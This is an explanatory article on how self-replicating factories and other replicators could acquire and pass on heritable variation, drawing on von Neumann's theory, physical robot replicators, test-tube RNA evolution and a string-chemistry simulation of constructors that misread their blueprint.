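# Heritable variation and selection in self-replicating manufacturing systems

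## What would a self-copying factory need in order to evolve?

A self-replicating manufacturing system is a set of machines that together can build more machines of the same kind, with or without imported parts and outside instructions. The theory goes back to the late 1940s, when the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could in principle build a copy of itself. Taylor and Dorin's history of the subject, *From Idea to Reality*, distinguishes replicators that only reproduce, replicators that can also evolve, and replicators that are also general-purpose manufacturing machines. Von Neumann wanted one design that did all of this. A manufacturer would presumably want a system that copies itself and makes products but doesn't evolve. As in biology, such a system evolves when machines differ, their offspring tend to share the differences, and the variants that leave more offspring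 become more common.

Suppose a factory builds a second factory with a bracket two millimetres too short, and the second then builds a third. If the bracket was short because a cutting tool slipped once, the third factory's bracket will be the right length, because the blueprint (the stored description from which each factory builds the next) still gives the right length. But if a digit in the first factory's blueprint had changed before building began, the second factory received both the wrong digit and the short bracket, and will pass both on. Most blueprint errors would make no difference or stop the factory working, but an occasional one might let a factory finish building its offspring sooner.

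### Von Neumann's machine and its tape

A machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes, which suggests that machines can only make things simpler than themselves, and von Neumann wanted to reconcile this with the fact that living things have become more elaborate over time. In a lecture of December 1949, printed in his *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966), he concluded that machines with fewer than some minimum number of parts can make only simpler machines, while those above that threshold can make others as complex as themselves or more so. He guessed that the minimum was in the millions of parts, but admitted that he had no good estimate. Taylor and Dorin describe him as wanting machines complex enough to tackle hard scientific and engineering problems, with reproduction and evolution as the means of getting them.

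The imagined setting is a large container of simple floating parts: girders, switches, "muscles" that contract, and devices that weld parts together or cut them apart. The machine that uses these parts has a tape, which is its blueprint, and the following components.

- The constructor, A, reads a tape that describes some machine X, picks up the parts it needs and builds X.
- The copier, B, duplicates the tape without interpreting it.
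- The controller, C, switches the other two on in turn, attaches a copy of the tape to the finished X, and cuts the pair loose.
- The ancillary machinery, D, is anything else the machine contains. In a factory it might be the line that turns out goods for customers.

Write φ(X) for the tape that describes X. If the tape describes the machine that carries it, the machine reproduces. In the notation of Taylor, in *On Self-Reproduction and Evolvability*, with an arrow for "builds":

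A + B + C + φ(A + B + C) → A + B + C + φ(A + B + C)

A follows the instructions on the tape, and B copies the tape's marks without interpreting them. The tape therefore need not include a description of itself, which would have to include a description of that description, and so on without end.

Von Neumann also considered a machine that inspects its own body and duplicates what it finds. He preferred a tape because a copier can run along it in a line, whereas the parts of a machine connect in every direction. A tape also stays unchanged during copying, while a working machine, as Taylor relates, would generally react to the inspection and change.

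B first makes two copies of the tape. A then uses up one while building the offspring, and the other goes to the offspring. (Taken literally, this leaves the parent with no tape. Arthur Burks, who edited the lectures, pointed out that a third copy would let it carry on.) An error in the copy that A uses up therefore changes the offspring's body but is not inherited. If the error is in the copy the offspring receives, that offspring is normal and the change appears in its children.

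The last step is to lengthen the tape so that it describes D as well. With M short for the constructor, copier and controller together:

M + φ(M + D) → M + D + φ(M + D)

Von Neumann proposed that a self-reproducer must be able to undergo changes that its offspring inherit, so that the definition would exclude crystals. A growing crystal makes more of itself, but nobody counts it as self-reproducing in any interesting sense. Sayama and Nehaniv (2024), in *Self-Reproduction and Evolution in Cellular Automata*, adopt this criterion and reserve the word "self-replication" for making exact copies.

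He used "mutation" to mean a random change to one element anywhere in the machine or its tape, and he expected the effect to depend on where the change occurred.

| Where the change falls | What he expected |
|---|---|
| The working A, B or C | The machine usually fails to reproduce completely |
| The tape's description of A, B or C | The offspring come out altered and sterile |
| The tape's description of D | The offspring contain D′ in place of D, and so do their offspring |

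An altered C, for example, may start A and B at the wrong moment, or fail to attach the tape. Reproduction does not depend on D, so A builds D′ from the altered passage, and B copies that passage as readily as the original. Von Neumann had given the same account, using different letters, in his 1948 lecture *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, where he compared the tape to a gene.

These are expectations about typical random damage, and he hedged them with "usually" and "most probably". He did not discuss the case where A still runs but reads some instruction differently.

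Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, found much the same pattern in software. The replicator was a very small language model, a program that predicts text one byte at a time. It emitted a 1,791-byte program that trained the model's successor. Over three generations, 43 of 60 offspring programs were exact copies. The other 17 contained errors and none worked, since almost every byte was necessary for reproduction. Hintze then padded the program with 1,027 bytes of comments, which the model copies but the computer never executes. One offspring had a misspelt word in a comment. All 20 of its children had the same misspelling, and so did all 20 offspring of one of those children. The comments correspond to D, but a misspelling there gives no advantage, so this lineage shows only inheritance.

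Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey of physical replicators, argue that because von Neumann designed his architecture to permit evolution, a safe manufacturing replicator can be simpler and need not be able to build everything a tape can describe. They quote the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler, who thought that building a replicator capable of evolution would be a separate and challenging goal. Drexler's view is plausible for the open-ended evolution von Neumann had in mind, but it does not rule out a small amount of unintended heritable variation.

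### What makes a variant spread

The biologist John Maynard Smith set three conditions for a "unit of evolution", which Freitas and Merkle apply to machines. The units must multiply, have heredity (like produces like), and have variability (heredity is sometimes inexact). For natural selection to act, the variants must also differ in survival or in how many offspring they leave, and offspring must tend to inherit that difference.

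A factory would not need genes to meet these requirements. *Natural Selection beyond Life?*, a workshop report on selection in non-living systems, defines heritable differences as the share of the differences among individuals that stems from differences among their parents. Differences among factories could meet that definition whether or not any blueprint contained an error.

Fire multiplies without heredity, an example from Maynard Smith that Szathmáry recounts in *The evolution of replicators*. A fire's colour, shape and temperature depend on outside conditions, not on whether a match or a burner lit it.

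A factory that copied itself perfectly would have multiplication and heredity but no variability, so its thousandth generation would be identical to its first. Hintze makes the same point about a language model that reproduces by copying its own file. Because the copy is exact, the model replicates but does not evolve. Freitas and Merkle call such replicators mere "units of selection". If an operator started with two designs, the faster one would still crowd out the slower, but selection would then have no differences left to act on. Even von Neumann's own detailed design, a pattern on a grid of cells that follow fixed rules, can pass on mutations but, as Sayama and Nehaniv observe, has no source of them.

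How little selection requires is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose that a factory takes 100 days to produce another, that the last 20 days are a test run, and that neither parent nor offspring starts building again until the test is over. A copying error deletes the instruction to run the test. The variant now needs only 80 days. If nothing else differs, the ratio of variants to ordinary factories grows by a factor of

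2^(t/80) ÷ 2^(t/100) = 2^(t/400)

after t days, so it doubles every 400 days. One variant among a thousand ordinary factories draws level in about eleven years, and after eleven more its descendants outnumber the rest a thousand to one. The variant need not be a good factory, either. If a quarter of the untested factories never worked at all, the variants would still multiply slightly faster than the tested ones.

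No machine in this example has a goal or compares itself with another, and the operators may not even know that the variant exists. More generally, the philosopher Daniel Dennett describes natural selection as an algorithm that is "substrate neutral", in the words of *Evolution at the Origins of Life?*, meaning that it works in any material that meets the conditions.

Sayama and Nehaniv list two further conditions for Darwinian evolution: finite lifetimes, and finite space and resources. In the example, the variant's share grows without either condition. With both, the ordinary factories eventually disappear, because old machines go out of use and new ones compete for space.

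### Three routes of inheritance

The short bracket could reach the third factory in at least three ways. In the blueprint route, the factories inherit a change in the copied description, such as the flipped digit. In the constructor route, the blueprint stays correct but the machinery that reads it has changed, so it misreads lengths and builds a successor that does the same. Researchers have since explored this possibility in software. In the physical route, a machine passes its own dimensions, wear or calibration to the parts it makes. For example, if the bracket holds the stop against which the factory cuts new brackets, a short one may produce more short ones.

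Freitas and Merkle include two examples of the physical route. Chris Phoenix, a writer on nanotechnology, suggested that a badly made robot arm might tend to build arms with the same fault. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the risks of advanced technology, imagined a lever with a defect that does not break it but recurs in every lever it helps make. He compared this to prions, misfolded proteins that cause other proteins to misfold without any change in DNA.

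The comparison suggests that the physical route can transmit fewer variants than a blueprint can. Szathmáry classes prions as replicators with limited heredity, meaning that they have roughly no more possible types than a realistic population has individuals. A string of k symbols of n kinds can take n^k forms, so a blueprint of only 100 binary digits has about 10^30 variants. A lever probably has only a few misshapen forms that would reproduce themselves. That would make a long series of improvements unlikely, though a single self-perpetuating defect could still spread if it sped up replication.

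Sayama and Nehaniv regard prions as a borderline, trivial case of replication, partly because they doubt that a single protein counts as an individual. This objection is weaker for factories, because the defective lever is part of a machine that anyone would count as an individual.

Inherited traits must also be stable enough for selection to act on them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001) reports that the biologist George Williams counted as a gene any hereditary information, whatever it is made of, on which selection acts several or many times faster than the information changes by itself. The length of a bracket could qualify, but if ordinary machining error changes it at random in every generation, a lineage may lose a useful length before selection can spread it.

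### Growth, breakdown and selection

Discussions of self-copying machines often fail to distinguish three worries. Uncontrolled growth means too many factories, and it can happen even if every copy is perfect. Breakdown means that faults accumulate over the generations until factories stop working or reproducing. It requires errors that persist, but no factory has to benefit from them, and whether it happens depends largely on how often errors occur. Selection for unwanted behaviour, the worry that bears on whether an industry of machines could evolve, requires a variant that still works, passes its change on to its offspring, and reproduces faster or lasts longer because of that change.

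Fixing one of these problems can leave another unsolved. Accurate copying cuts off the supply of new variants but does not limit the number of factories. If the number is capped instead, variants can still arise and spread. Suppose the operators of the thousand factories allow no increase, and scrap old factories at random to make room for new ones. The variant that skips its test run still copies itself in 80 days, while the others take 100. Unless the operators happen to scrap it early, its descendants will make up half the factories in about eleven years.

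## How far have physical replicators got, and has any of them evolved?

Nobody appears to have built a machine that makes a complete copy of itself from raw materials. Most kinematic replicators (machines that copy themselves by moving and assembling physical parts) only join parts that people supply, and there seems to be no report of one evolving by natural selection. RNA and DNA molecules, however, have evolved in test tubes since the 1960s with the help of added enzymes, and these experiments are probably the best evidence of how selection affects replicating matter.

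### Joining ready-made parts

In the 1950s the British geneticist Lionel Penrose built replicators out of wood. *From Idea to Reality* describes the simplest. Penrose put loose blocks of two shapes, A and B, in a channel too low for them to pass one another, and shook it from side to side. The blocks collided but never hooked together. But if he first put in a linked pair as a seed, it tipped the blocks that struck it into a position where they could link, and more pairs could form until the loose blocks ran out.

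The blocks could hook together as A-B or as B-A, and each kind of seed produced only its own kind, which is a very limited form of heredity. Seeds of both kinds in one channel would have competed for blocks, but neither produced anything new. Penrose later built chains that copied themselves somewhat as DNA strands do. He argued that such chains could mutate and that natural selection could act on them, but he did not demonstrate either.

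In the same year, Homer Jacobson, a chemist at Brooklyn College, published a description of a replicator based on a model railway. Two kinds of car circulated on an oval track with sidings. The A cars held assembly instructions in a device modelled on the punch card, and the B cars could sense other cars and switch the points. The seed was an A car coupled to a B car on one siding. This pair detected another A and another B as they passed and steered them onto the next siding, where they formed a second pair. The number of sidings limited the number of copies.

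Every A car held its instructions before it joined a pair. A change in the seed's instructions might have stopped it from building anything, but any offspring would still have had the standard instructions. Jacobson sketched a version in which the parent would copy its instructions into the offspring, but never built it.

Jacobson remarked that living things are complex assemblies of simple parts, while his models were simple assemblies of complex parts. Much the same is true of the robot that Victor Zykov, Hod Lipson and colleagues at Cornell University presented in *Self-reproducing machines* (2005). It was a stack of four ten-centimetre cubes that could swivel and grip one another with magnets. The stack bent over, set down its top cube, and added fresh cubes from fixed feeding points. One stack could not reach over another of the same height, so the half-built copy helped to finish itself.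 The process took about two and a half minutes. The researchers supplied the cubes with motors and electronics inside, and they demonstrated one round of copying, with no inherited differences. (Saul Griffith and colleagues built electronic tiles that copy a string and correct errors as they do so.)

*How to Build a Biological Machine Using Engineering Materials and Methods* (Ellery, 2020) describes a floating system, related to Penrose's blocks, that is driven by temperature. Each plastic piece contains a permanent magnet and two softer magnets that lose their pull at different temperatures. When cold, the pieces link into double strands. Warming splits these into single strands, which then act as templates for new partners.

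In *Kinematic self-replication in reconfigurable organisms* (2021), Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues used living cells as parts. They took stem cells from frog embryos and let them form balls of about 3,000 cells, which grew beating hairs and began to swim. The researchers put twelve balls in a dish with about 60,000 loose cells, and the swimming pushed some of the loose cells into piles. A pile of at least 50 cells could develop into a new swimming ball in five days. The researchers then moved the offspring to a dish of fresh cells for the next round. No offspring formed in dishes without parents.

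These lines soon died out. Four of the five trials lasted one generation and the other lasted two, because the offspring became fewer and smaller until they were too small to swim. The researchers then searched for better parent shapes in simulation, using an evolutionary algorithm that repeatedly mutated the shapes and kept those that produced the most generations. One of the best was a C shape, and when they made real parents of that shape, replication lasted up to four rounds.

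Mutation and selection took place only in the computer, and the C-shaped parents had round offspring. Still, part of the parents' advantage persisted. Across the eight trials, larger first generations of offspring tended to be followed by more generations (correlation 0.93). This advantage seems temporary, and selection could do little with it unless lineages could keep or increase their size.

In *Robots as models of evolving systems* (2022), Wang, Phan and colleagues gave each robot a six-byte genome that could mutate. The robots could die, be reborn and breed, and deaths in a stressful environment lowered the population's genetic diversity. However, the robots didn't build anything. Only their genomes reproduced, and people had built their bodies.

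### Making the parts

None of these replicators makes its own parts. Closure, the share of its own parts that a system can make, is therefore zero for the blocks, trains and cubes.

The German computer pioneer Konrad Zuse wanted full closure, and in a 1957 lecture he imagined a workshop with enough different machine tools to make copies of them all. He later made prototypes of some components. In 1956 the mathematician Edward Moore had proposed "artificial living plants", machines that would take materials from air, water and soil, run on sunlight and copy themselves until people harvested them. He thought $50–70 million and five to ten years might be enough to develop them if all went well. According to *From Idea to Reality*, Moore also advised against letting such a machine evolve, "lest it take on undesirable characteristics".

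NASA worked out a much more detailed design in a 1980 summer study, published as *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982) and co-edited by Robert Freitas. The team proposed landing a seed factory of about 100 tonnes on the Moon, where it would mine the soil and build another factory of the same size in about a year. They divided closure into three questions: whether the factory can make every kind of part, whether it can make enough of each, and whether it can make them fast enough. They expected it might have to import light but hard-to-make items at first, such as microelectronics and ball bearings. Components or materials that a replicator needs but cannot make are called vitamin parts. The factory was never built.

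Even a small need for vitamin parts becomes a large one as the population grows. If a 100-tonne factory can make 95% of its own mass, each copy needs five tonnes of imports. After ten doublings there are 1,023 new factories, which together have needed more than 5,000 tonnes. The percentage also depends on what one counts. Computer chips are a tiny share of a factory's weight but may be harder to make than everything else in it.

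The best-known machine with partial closure is RepRap, a 3D printer that the engineer Adrian Bowyer and colleagues developed at the University of Bath. It prints many of its own plastic parts, which by the project's own count make up roughly half of its parts, excluding nuts and bolts. People buy the motors, metal rods and electronics and assemble the printer by hand. In 2008 a printer made from parts that another RepRap had printed began printing parts for a third, and users have since built many more.

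Closure affects inheritance as well as growth, because a part from outside the lineage does not carry the parent's errors. A misadjusted printer might pass on a misshapen bracket, but it could not pass on a faulty motor. A RepRap also does not copy its own plans, which are computer files that people download, so a printing error does not change them. RepRap designs have changed a great deal over the years, but mainly because users edited the files and selected which versions to build.

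Ellery, an engineer at Carleton University in Canada, is working towards a self-replicating machine for the Moon. His group is trying to 3D-print electric motors from basic materials, because he regards motors as the critical component of any general-purpose constructor. The group has made progress on motors but has not built a self-copying machine, so there are no generations yet. Ellery proposes copying the machine's stored data from one magnetic memory to another by induction, which he compares to DNA replication. If the data included the machine's blueprint, this would be a copier in von Neumann's sense, and the machine's offspring could inherit copying errors.

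Robots have also started to absorb parts. *Robot Metabolism* (2025), by Philippe Martin Wyder, Hod Lipson and colleagues, describes motorised bars with magnetic ends that can crawl and link up to form larger robots. A tetrahedron made of these bars picked up an extra one, used it as a walking stick and moved downhill about two-thirds faster. The robots assembled themselves and grew, but they used complete bars supplied by the researchers and produced no line of copies, and there was no inheritance.

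Two makers of humanoid robots have announced plans that sound closer to replication. In February 2025 Apptronik said that its Apollo robots would work in the plants of Jabil, its manufacturing partner, and might eventually help to build more Apollos. In March 2025 Figure announced a factory whose first production line could make up to 12,000 robots a year, and said that its own robots would work there. Neither announcement demonstrated a robot building its successor. Even if the plans succeed, the robots will do only part of the assembly, alongside other machines and with bought-in components, and the blueprint will stay in the company's files.

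No published demonstration appears to show a machine that both builds a working offspring from parts it has made and gives that offspring a copy of its own blueprint. None appears to show a variant that arose by accident, copied itself faster than the others and spread. The lack of such results is only weak evidence that machines cannot evolve, because most lines of replicating machines lasted only a few generations and most of the machines could not pass on a new difference.

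### Selection in the test tube

RNA is a chain of four kinds of chemical unit, and an enzyme can copy it one unit at a time. In 1967 the biologist Sol Spiegelman's group mixed RNA from Qβ, a virus that infects bacteria, with the virus's copying enzyme and a supply of loose units. They moved a little of the mixture to a fresh tube of ingredients and let copying resume, repeating this 74 times. *Constructive Approaches for Understanding the Origin of Self-Replication and Evolution* (Ichihashi and Yomo, 2016) reports that each round yielded more RNA while the strands became shorter. The final strand had lost all three of the virus's genes but kept the sequence that the enzyme recognises.

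The RNA no longer needed its genes, because nothing in the tube could translate them and the experimenters supplied the enzyme that copied it. If a strand half as long takes half as long to copy, it doubles twenty times while the full strand doubles ten times, so its numbers relative to the full strand grow about a thousandfold. Duim and Otto (2017), in *Towards open-ended evolution in self-replicating molecular systems*, take the result as a warning that replication, mutation and selection need not lead to greater complexity. Spiegelman's RNA could also adapt in ways other than shortening. When the group added a little ethidium bromide, a chemical that hinders RNA copying, the strands acquired three mutations in 25 transfers and became more resistant to it.

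Many other molecules copy themselves without evolving. Of the self-replicating systems that Ichihashi and Yomo reviewed, only four had replication, heritable variation and selection, and all four copied RNA or DNA unit by unit. The rest, which included short proteins, bubbles of fatty molecules and RNA that joins ready-made fragments, had no heritable variation. Penrose's pairs and Zykov's cubes are more like this group. When a replicator copies itself by joining a few large pieces, few errors are small enough for the copy to still work.

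Experimenters have tried to make replication depend on a useful task, with mixed success. Gerald Joyce's laboratory used RNA that had to join a short piece of genetic material to its own end. The piece contained the start signal for a copying enzyme, so strands that failed to join it were not supposed to multiply. Wright and Joyce ran 300 transfers, after which the dominant strand had 15 mutations and was about 10,000 times better at the joining reaction. In a separate experiment with the same kind of system, a small strand called RNA-Z took over within a few hours. It could not perform the reaction, but it replicated by a quicker route that the experimenters had not planned.

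Paegel and Joyce (2008), in *Darwinian Evolution on a Chip*, automated the process. They started with two billion variants of a joining RNA in a tiny loop of channels. Whenever the population had grown tenfold, a computer discarded nine-tenths of it and added fresh ingredients. The computer did this 500 times in 70 hours. In stages, the researchers reduced the concentration of the piece that the RNA had to attach from 1 to 0.05 micromolar. They also took the RNA out between stages and added random mutations, so not all of the variation came from ordinary copying errors.

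All the strands the researchers sequenced at the end had the same 11 mutations. Selection had improved the RNA's use of the scarce piece: the strand they tested could work with it at a concentration about 90 times lower than the original needed, although its top speed had hardly changed. One pair of mutations halved the reaction rate when added to the original RNA but increased it in combination with the others, so testing each change alone would have missed this benefit.

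Spiegelman's and Joyce's strands relied on enzymes from outside. Ichihashi and Yomo's group built a system closer to a factory, in which the RNA carries the gene for its own copying enzyme and supplied machinery reads that gene. In an open mixture, replication declined and was undetectable after 17 rounds. Most mutations ruined the enzyme, but strands with a ruined gene were copied just as well, because they could use enzymes made from intact strands. Very short strands with no enzyme gene also appeared, and these were copied even faster, which reduced the copying of the other strands.

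The group then divided the mixture into droplets about two micrometres across. Most droplets held at most one strand, so a strand with a broken gene usually could no longer use an enzyme made from another strand. The yield per round rose more than a hundredfold within 30 rounds. After 128 rounds, the RNA had 38 mutations and its gene still worked.

### Tiles and synthetic cells

Nadrian Seeman, Paul Chaikin and colleagues made larger replicators from DNA, which can be folded into tiles whose edges stick to matching edges. In *Exponential growth and selection in self-replicating materials from DNA origami rafts* (2017), the group reported that copies of a seed pattern doubled with each cycle of temperature and ultraviolet light, reaching more than seven million in 24 cycles. They also grew two populations whose binding depended on acidity, and showed that the environment could select between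 them. The group had designed both kinds and had made copying as accurate as they could.

Zhou, Sha and colleagues (2021) then introduced errors on purpose in *Mutations in artificial self-replicating tiles*. They mixed four kinds of tile, A, B, C and D, and seeded the mixture only with AB pairs. An AB pair normally lines up new A and B tiles, which ultraviolet light bonds together. Heat then releases the new pair, which can act as a parent in the next cycle. The researchers made the sticky edges of C and D so similar to those of A and B that an AB parent produced a CD pair about 3.5% of the time. The CD pairs then produced more CD pairs.

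When both kinds grew at about the same rate, their numbers moved closer together over 15 cycles. When the researchers limited AB to doubling but let CD produce larger litters, CD matched AB's numbers within five cycles and then dominated. In this experiment, a heritable error clearly spread because it sped up replication, but the conditions were very restricted. The only possible mutant was one the researchers had designed, and it could multiply only because they added C and D tiles after every cycle.

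In *Darwinian Evolution of Self-Replicating DNA in a Synthetic Protocell*, Abil, Restrepo Sierra and colleagues (2024) made artificial cells by enclosing DNA and a purified protein-making system in bubbles of fatty membrane. The DNA encoded two proteins that copy it, and the researchers supplied most of the rest. In their main procedure, they opened the bubbles after each round, made more copies of the DNA with a standard laboratory method, and put them into new bubbles.

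The first series improved replication at least fivefold in 12 rounds. A repeat kept replicating but showed no improvement. A third series, with a less accurate copying protein, did improve, but contamination from the first seems to have affected it. Evolution in this system is therefore possible but not reliable over a dozen rounds. The group had found that their original DNA produced a shorter fragment by recombining at a repeated sequence. They feared the fragment might be a parasite, and altered one of the repeats so that fewer fragments formed.

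Sierra Heras and Danelon (2026), in *Autocatalytic selection of gene functions in synthetic cells*, wanted to add genes without losing them. Shorter DNA tends to outcompete longer DNA unless replication depends on the extra gene, so they added the gene for an enzyme that the system needs to read DNA and cut the outside supply of that enzyme to a thirtieth. In bubbles, the longer DNA, which carried the gene, multiplied 2.7-fold and its shorter competitor 1.6-fold. In an open mixture, where both could use the enzyme, the shorter DNA multiplied about 48-fold and the longer DNA 6-fold.

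Dependence on vitamin parts also caused problems for their system. Replication worked poorly at first, possibly because the manufacturer had changed the recipe of the protein-making kit. The researchers had to adjust the ingredients before the DNA would copy itself properly again.

Synthetic molecules can evolve in the laboratory. *Darwinian Evolution Emerges in Synthetic Chemical Systems* describes rings of peptide-based molecules that stack into fibres. The fibres grow, break when stirred, and grow again. With a dye and light, they help to produce the material from which new rings form. In a flow reactor, which removes old fibres as new material arrives, mutants that were better at helping to produce this material came to dominate.

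### What carries over to factories

Selection tends to remove functions that replication does not need. If an error deleted the production line for customers' goods from a factory's blueprint, and the factory could still copy itself, it would probably do so faster, much as Spiegelman's RNA did without its genes. An operator could make replication depend on producing those goods, but RNA-Z is a reason not to assume that it will stay dependent.

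The droplet experiments suggest a less obvious risk. In those experiments, isolation stopped the molecular free riders but also made adaptation possible. Similarly, if factories share tools and parts freely, a factory that has stopped making some of them could rely on those made by its neighbours. Restricting each factory to its own output would put a factory with this defect at a disadvantage, but it would also favour any factory that became better at copying itself.

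Self-replicating factories would reproduce far more slowly than Paegel and Joyce's molecules, and in much smaller numbers. The 500 tenfold expansions in their experiment amount to about 1,660 doublings. If each factory takes 100 days to build another, that many doublings would take about 455 years. Their chip also began with two billion variants, while an industry might have a few thousand factories and few new errors in each generation. Selection could still spread a useful error once one appeared, but that might take a very long time.

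Factories may also be more fragile than the simplest molecular systems. Spiegelman's enzyme would copy a strand with ruined genes as readily as an intact one, whereas a factory with a ruined constructor leaves no offspring. Strands that encode their own copying enzymes are a better comparison, and the DNA version improved in one series but not in its repeat. Even among molecules, Duim and Otto found no case of open-ended evolution, which keeps producing new forms. The experiments support a narrower concern, that replicators may lose functions, get around checks or use scarce inputs more efficiently.

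## Can an error be inherited when the blueprint is unchanged?

Phoenix and Yudkowsky both thought that an error could be inherited without any change to the blueprint. Their examples, the faulty robot arm and the defective lever, come from Freitas and Merkle. Phoenix called the effect "physical mutation" and argued that even a replicator with few features is susceptible to it. The arm would not have to reproduce its fault every time, since a tendency to do so is already a form of heredity. Yudkowsky described the lever's defect as heritable information that "bypasses the manufacturing instruction streams". Neither pointed to a machine that had behaved this way.

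*Constructor Theory of Life* (2014), by the physicist Chiara Marletto, supports the opposite view. It concludes that an accurate self-reproducer must copy a recipe and build a new body from it. Errors in building then do not spread, because the new body comes from the recipe and is not a copy of the old body. This is right for a bracket that plays no part in making the next bracket. But a factory has to follow its recipe with whatever tools and instruction-reading machinery it has, and an error in those may pass to the next factory.

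### A gauge through three generations

Suppose every factory measures all its parts against a metal gauge that is meant to be exactly 100 mm long. Factory 1 has a correct gauge, but its cutting tool slips while making Factory 2's gauge, which comes out at 99.9 mm. When Factory 2 builds Factory 3, the blueprint calls for a 300 mm lever, so Factory 2 measures off three gauge lengths and makes a lever of 299.7 mm. The blueprint also calls for a 100 mm gauge, and Factory 2 makes one of 99.9 mm. Factory 3 is therefore slightly too small, and because it has the same short gauge, it builds its offspring at the same reduced size.

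Comparing the blueprint with the original would not reveal the error, because every digit is correct. Factory 2's inspection would miss it too, since it checks the lever against the gauge that made it short. Factory 3 probably works, because the parts made with the short gauge have all shrunk in proportion and still fit one another. Bought-in "vitamin" parts could reveal the gauge error by accident, since the seat for a 50 mm bearing would be 0.05 mm too small and the bearing might not go in.

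The short gauge might even bring a small advantage. A factory that is 0.1% smaller in every direction needs about 0.3% less metal. If the supply of metal limits how fast factories are built, and an ordinary factory takes 100 days to copy itself, a small one would take 99.7 days. The ratio of small factories to ordinary ones would then double about every 91 years. A larger error would give a larger advantage, but would also be more likely to stop the factory from working.

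Ordinary machine tools transfer their errors to the parts they make. The University of Utah's *Fundamentals of Errors*, a lecture on precision machines, explains that a machine tool tracks the positions of its moving components rather than directly tracking the path of its cutting edge, and that any deviation in those components affects the workpiece. If the bearings that guide the movement are not straight, a part meant to be a perfect cylinder will not be one. If that part goes into another machine tool, the error may reach the next generation.

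Whether a tool passes on errors to what it makes depends on how the tool works. Edwin Battison's history of screw-cutting, *Screw-Thread Cutting by the Master-Screw Method since 1480*, compares two lathes. Henry Maudslay's lathe guided the cutting tool along slides that had to be made parallel to the axis on which the work turned, so it could pass on only the accuracy built into it. An earlier lathe, known from drawings in a manuscript called the Hausbuch, could generate a true cylinder through the way it moved. A factory that used more processes like the Hausbuch lathe's would pass on fewer errors of shape.

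Machine-tool makers already build machines with machines of the same make. In Hanson's *Exploring mother machines*, a vice president of the manufacturer Mazak says that the company makes all its machine tools on its own products. The head of another maker's American branch describes how cutting hard metals wears out screws and spindles until accuracy falls. No one seems to have published measurements of how much of one machine's error reappears in the machines it helps to build. People also intervene at many points. At a company in Ohio, for example, workers used to cut a part roughly, measure it on a separate instrument and cut it again. An independent instrument would have caught the short gauge if it was accurate enough. The Ohio company's newer machine turned out to be about as accurate as the instrument that checked its work.

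*Paramecium*, a single-celled organism with rows of beating hairs on its surface, provides a clearer case over many generations. Beisson and Sonneborn produced cells in which some rows were reversed, and their descendants had reversed rows too, without any genetic change. *Origins of cellular geometry* explains that the cell always places the base of a new hair at a fixed position relative to an existing base, so a reversed row grows by adding more reversed hairs. According to *The Transformation Experiment of Frederick Griffith II*, the components are unchanged and only their arrangement is different. A factory that lined up each new rail against an old one could pass on a crooked layout in much the same way.

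### Misreading a correct blueprint

In the constructor route, the error changes what the instructions mean. For example, a blueprint might be written in part numbers, and the constructor might have a rack of numbered samples. When the blueprint calls for part 7, the constructor looks at sample 7, a steel pin, and makes another like it. The blueprint also describes the next constructor, including its rack, and the instruction for filling slot 7 is only "part 7".

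Suppose a constructor mistakenly puts a brass pin in slot 7 of its offspring's rack. The offspring's own body has steel pins, but when it builds a constructor, it uses a brass pin wherever a 7 appears in the blueprint. The new constructor has brass pins throughout its body and a brass pin in slot 7, as do all its descendants. If brass is strong enough for the job, the line can continue indefinitely with an unchanged blueprint.

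Von Neumann left out constructors that still work but misread an instruction. *Semantic closure demonstrated by the evolution of a universal constructor architecture* (Clark, Hickinbotham and Stepney, 2017) reports such constructors in a simulation. The simulated chemistry, Stringmol, consists of strings of characters in a container. When two strings meet they may bind, and the computer then runs the pair as a program, which can write a new string. Strings also decay at random, so a kind disappears if the others don't replace it. The researchers used four kinds of string.

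- The genome is the blueprint. It describes the other three strings in code, and needs nine characters to describe each character of theirs.
- The copier duplicates the genome without interpreting it.
- The expressor is the constructor. It contains a look-up table, which works like the rack of samples: for each code in the genome, the expressor finds the matching entry and writes the character given there.
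- The payload, HELLOWORLD, does nothing. It stands for von Neumann's ancillary machinery.

Each time a program copied a character, it had a one in two million chance of writing the wrong one. The same chance applied during building and during copying of the genome. The researchers ran 500 trials, each starting with 50 copiers, 50 expressors and 50 genomes in a container and ending when nothing was left. They looked for takeovers, in which a mutated string completely replaced at least one of the original kinds while the system went on reproducing.

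They found 39 takeovers. In 32 of these, the copier, the expressor or both had changed, so altered reproductive machinery was not always sterile.

| Where the first error occurred | Original genome survived | Altered genome took over |
|---|---:|---:|
| While building from the genome | 4 | 0 |
| While copying the genome | 12 | 23 |

Run 121 is the simplest example of the constructor route. An original expressor, E0, made an error while building another and produced E1. E1 worked, but its look-up table was different, so it read the original genome as describing a third version, E2. When E2 read the same genome, it also built E2. E1 could not make more of itself and soon vanished. E0 and E2 could both reproduce, and their numbers rose and fell until no E0 remained. The genome, copier and payload were the same at the end as at the beginning.

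Clark and colleagues concede that this change was somewhat superficial, because it affected only the expressor string. Other takeovers affected other strings too. In run 106, the new expressor read the original genome as describing a different copier, which also worked. In run 9, a copied genome containing an error produced an altered expressor and then died out. The altered expressor read the original genome differently and started a line that replaced the original expressor. This line also used the original genome to build a different payload.

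The 12 takeovers that began with a copying error but kept the original genome suggest that operators who replace a corrupted blueprint with the correct one might not remove the effects of the corruption. The corrupted blueprint could already have produced a constructor that would misread the correct one.

### Collapse and drift

None of the 500 containers survived indefinitely, and half were extinct within about 4.7 million time steps. The number of different strings rose sharply, and the working system decayed as the strings competed. Clark and colleagues call this "bureaucratic death" because no single string clearly causes it. In earlier Stringmol experiments, a parasite usually multiplied until the system died, but that never happened here.

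They think one error in an expressor can start the process. The misbuilt expressor builds others with further errors, those build still more variants, and eventually too few strings work together for reproduction to continue. In an industry, this would be a breakdown rather than selection. Axel Kowald has modelled a related decline in self-copying space probes.

The takeovers are weaker evidence of selection than of inheritance. In run 121, E0 and E2 were equally good at binding to the genome and reading it, so chance determined which survived, a process biologists call neutral drift. Drift also determined which expressor took over in run 9, and in run 87 an altered genome replaced the original after a long random walk. An inherited misreading could presumably spread by selection if it made construction faster, but these runs include no clear example.

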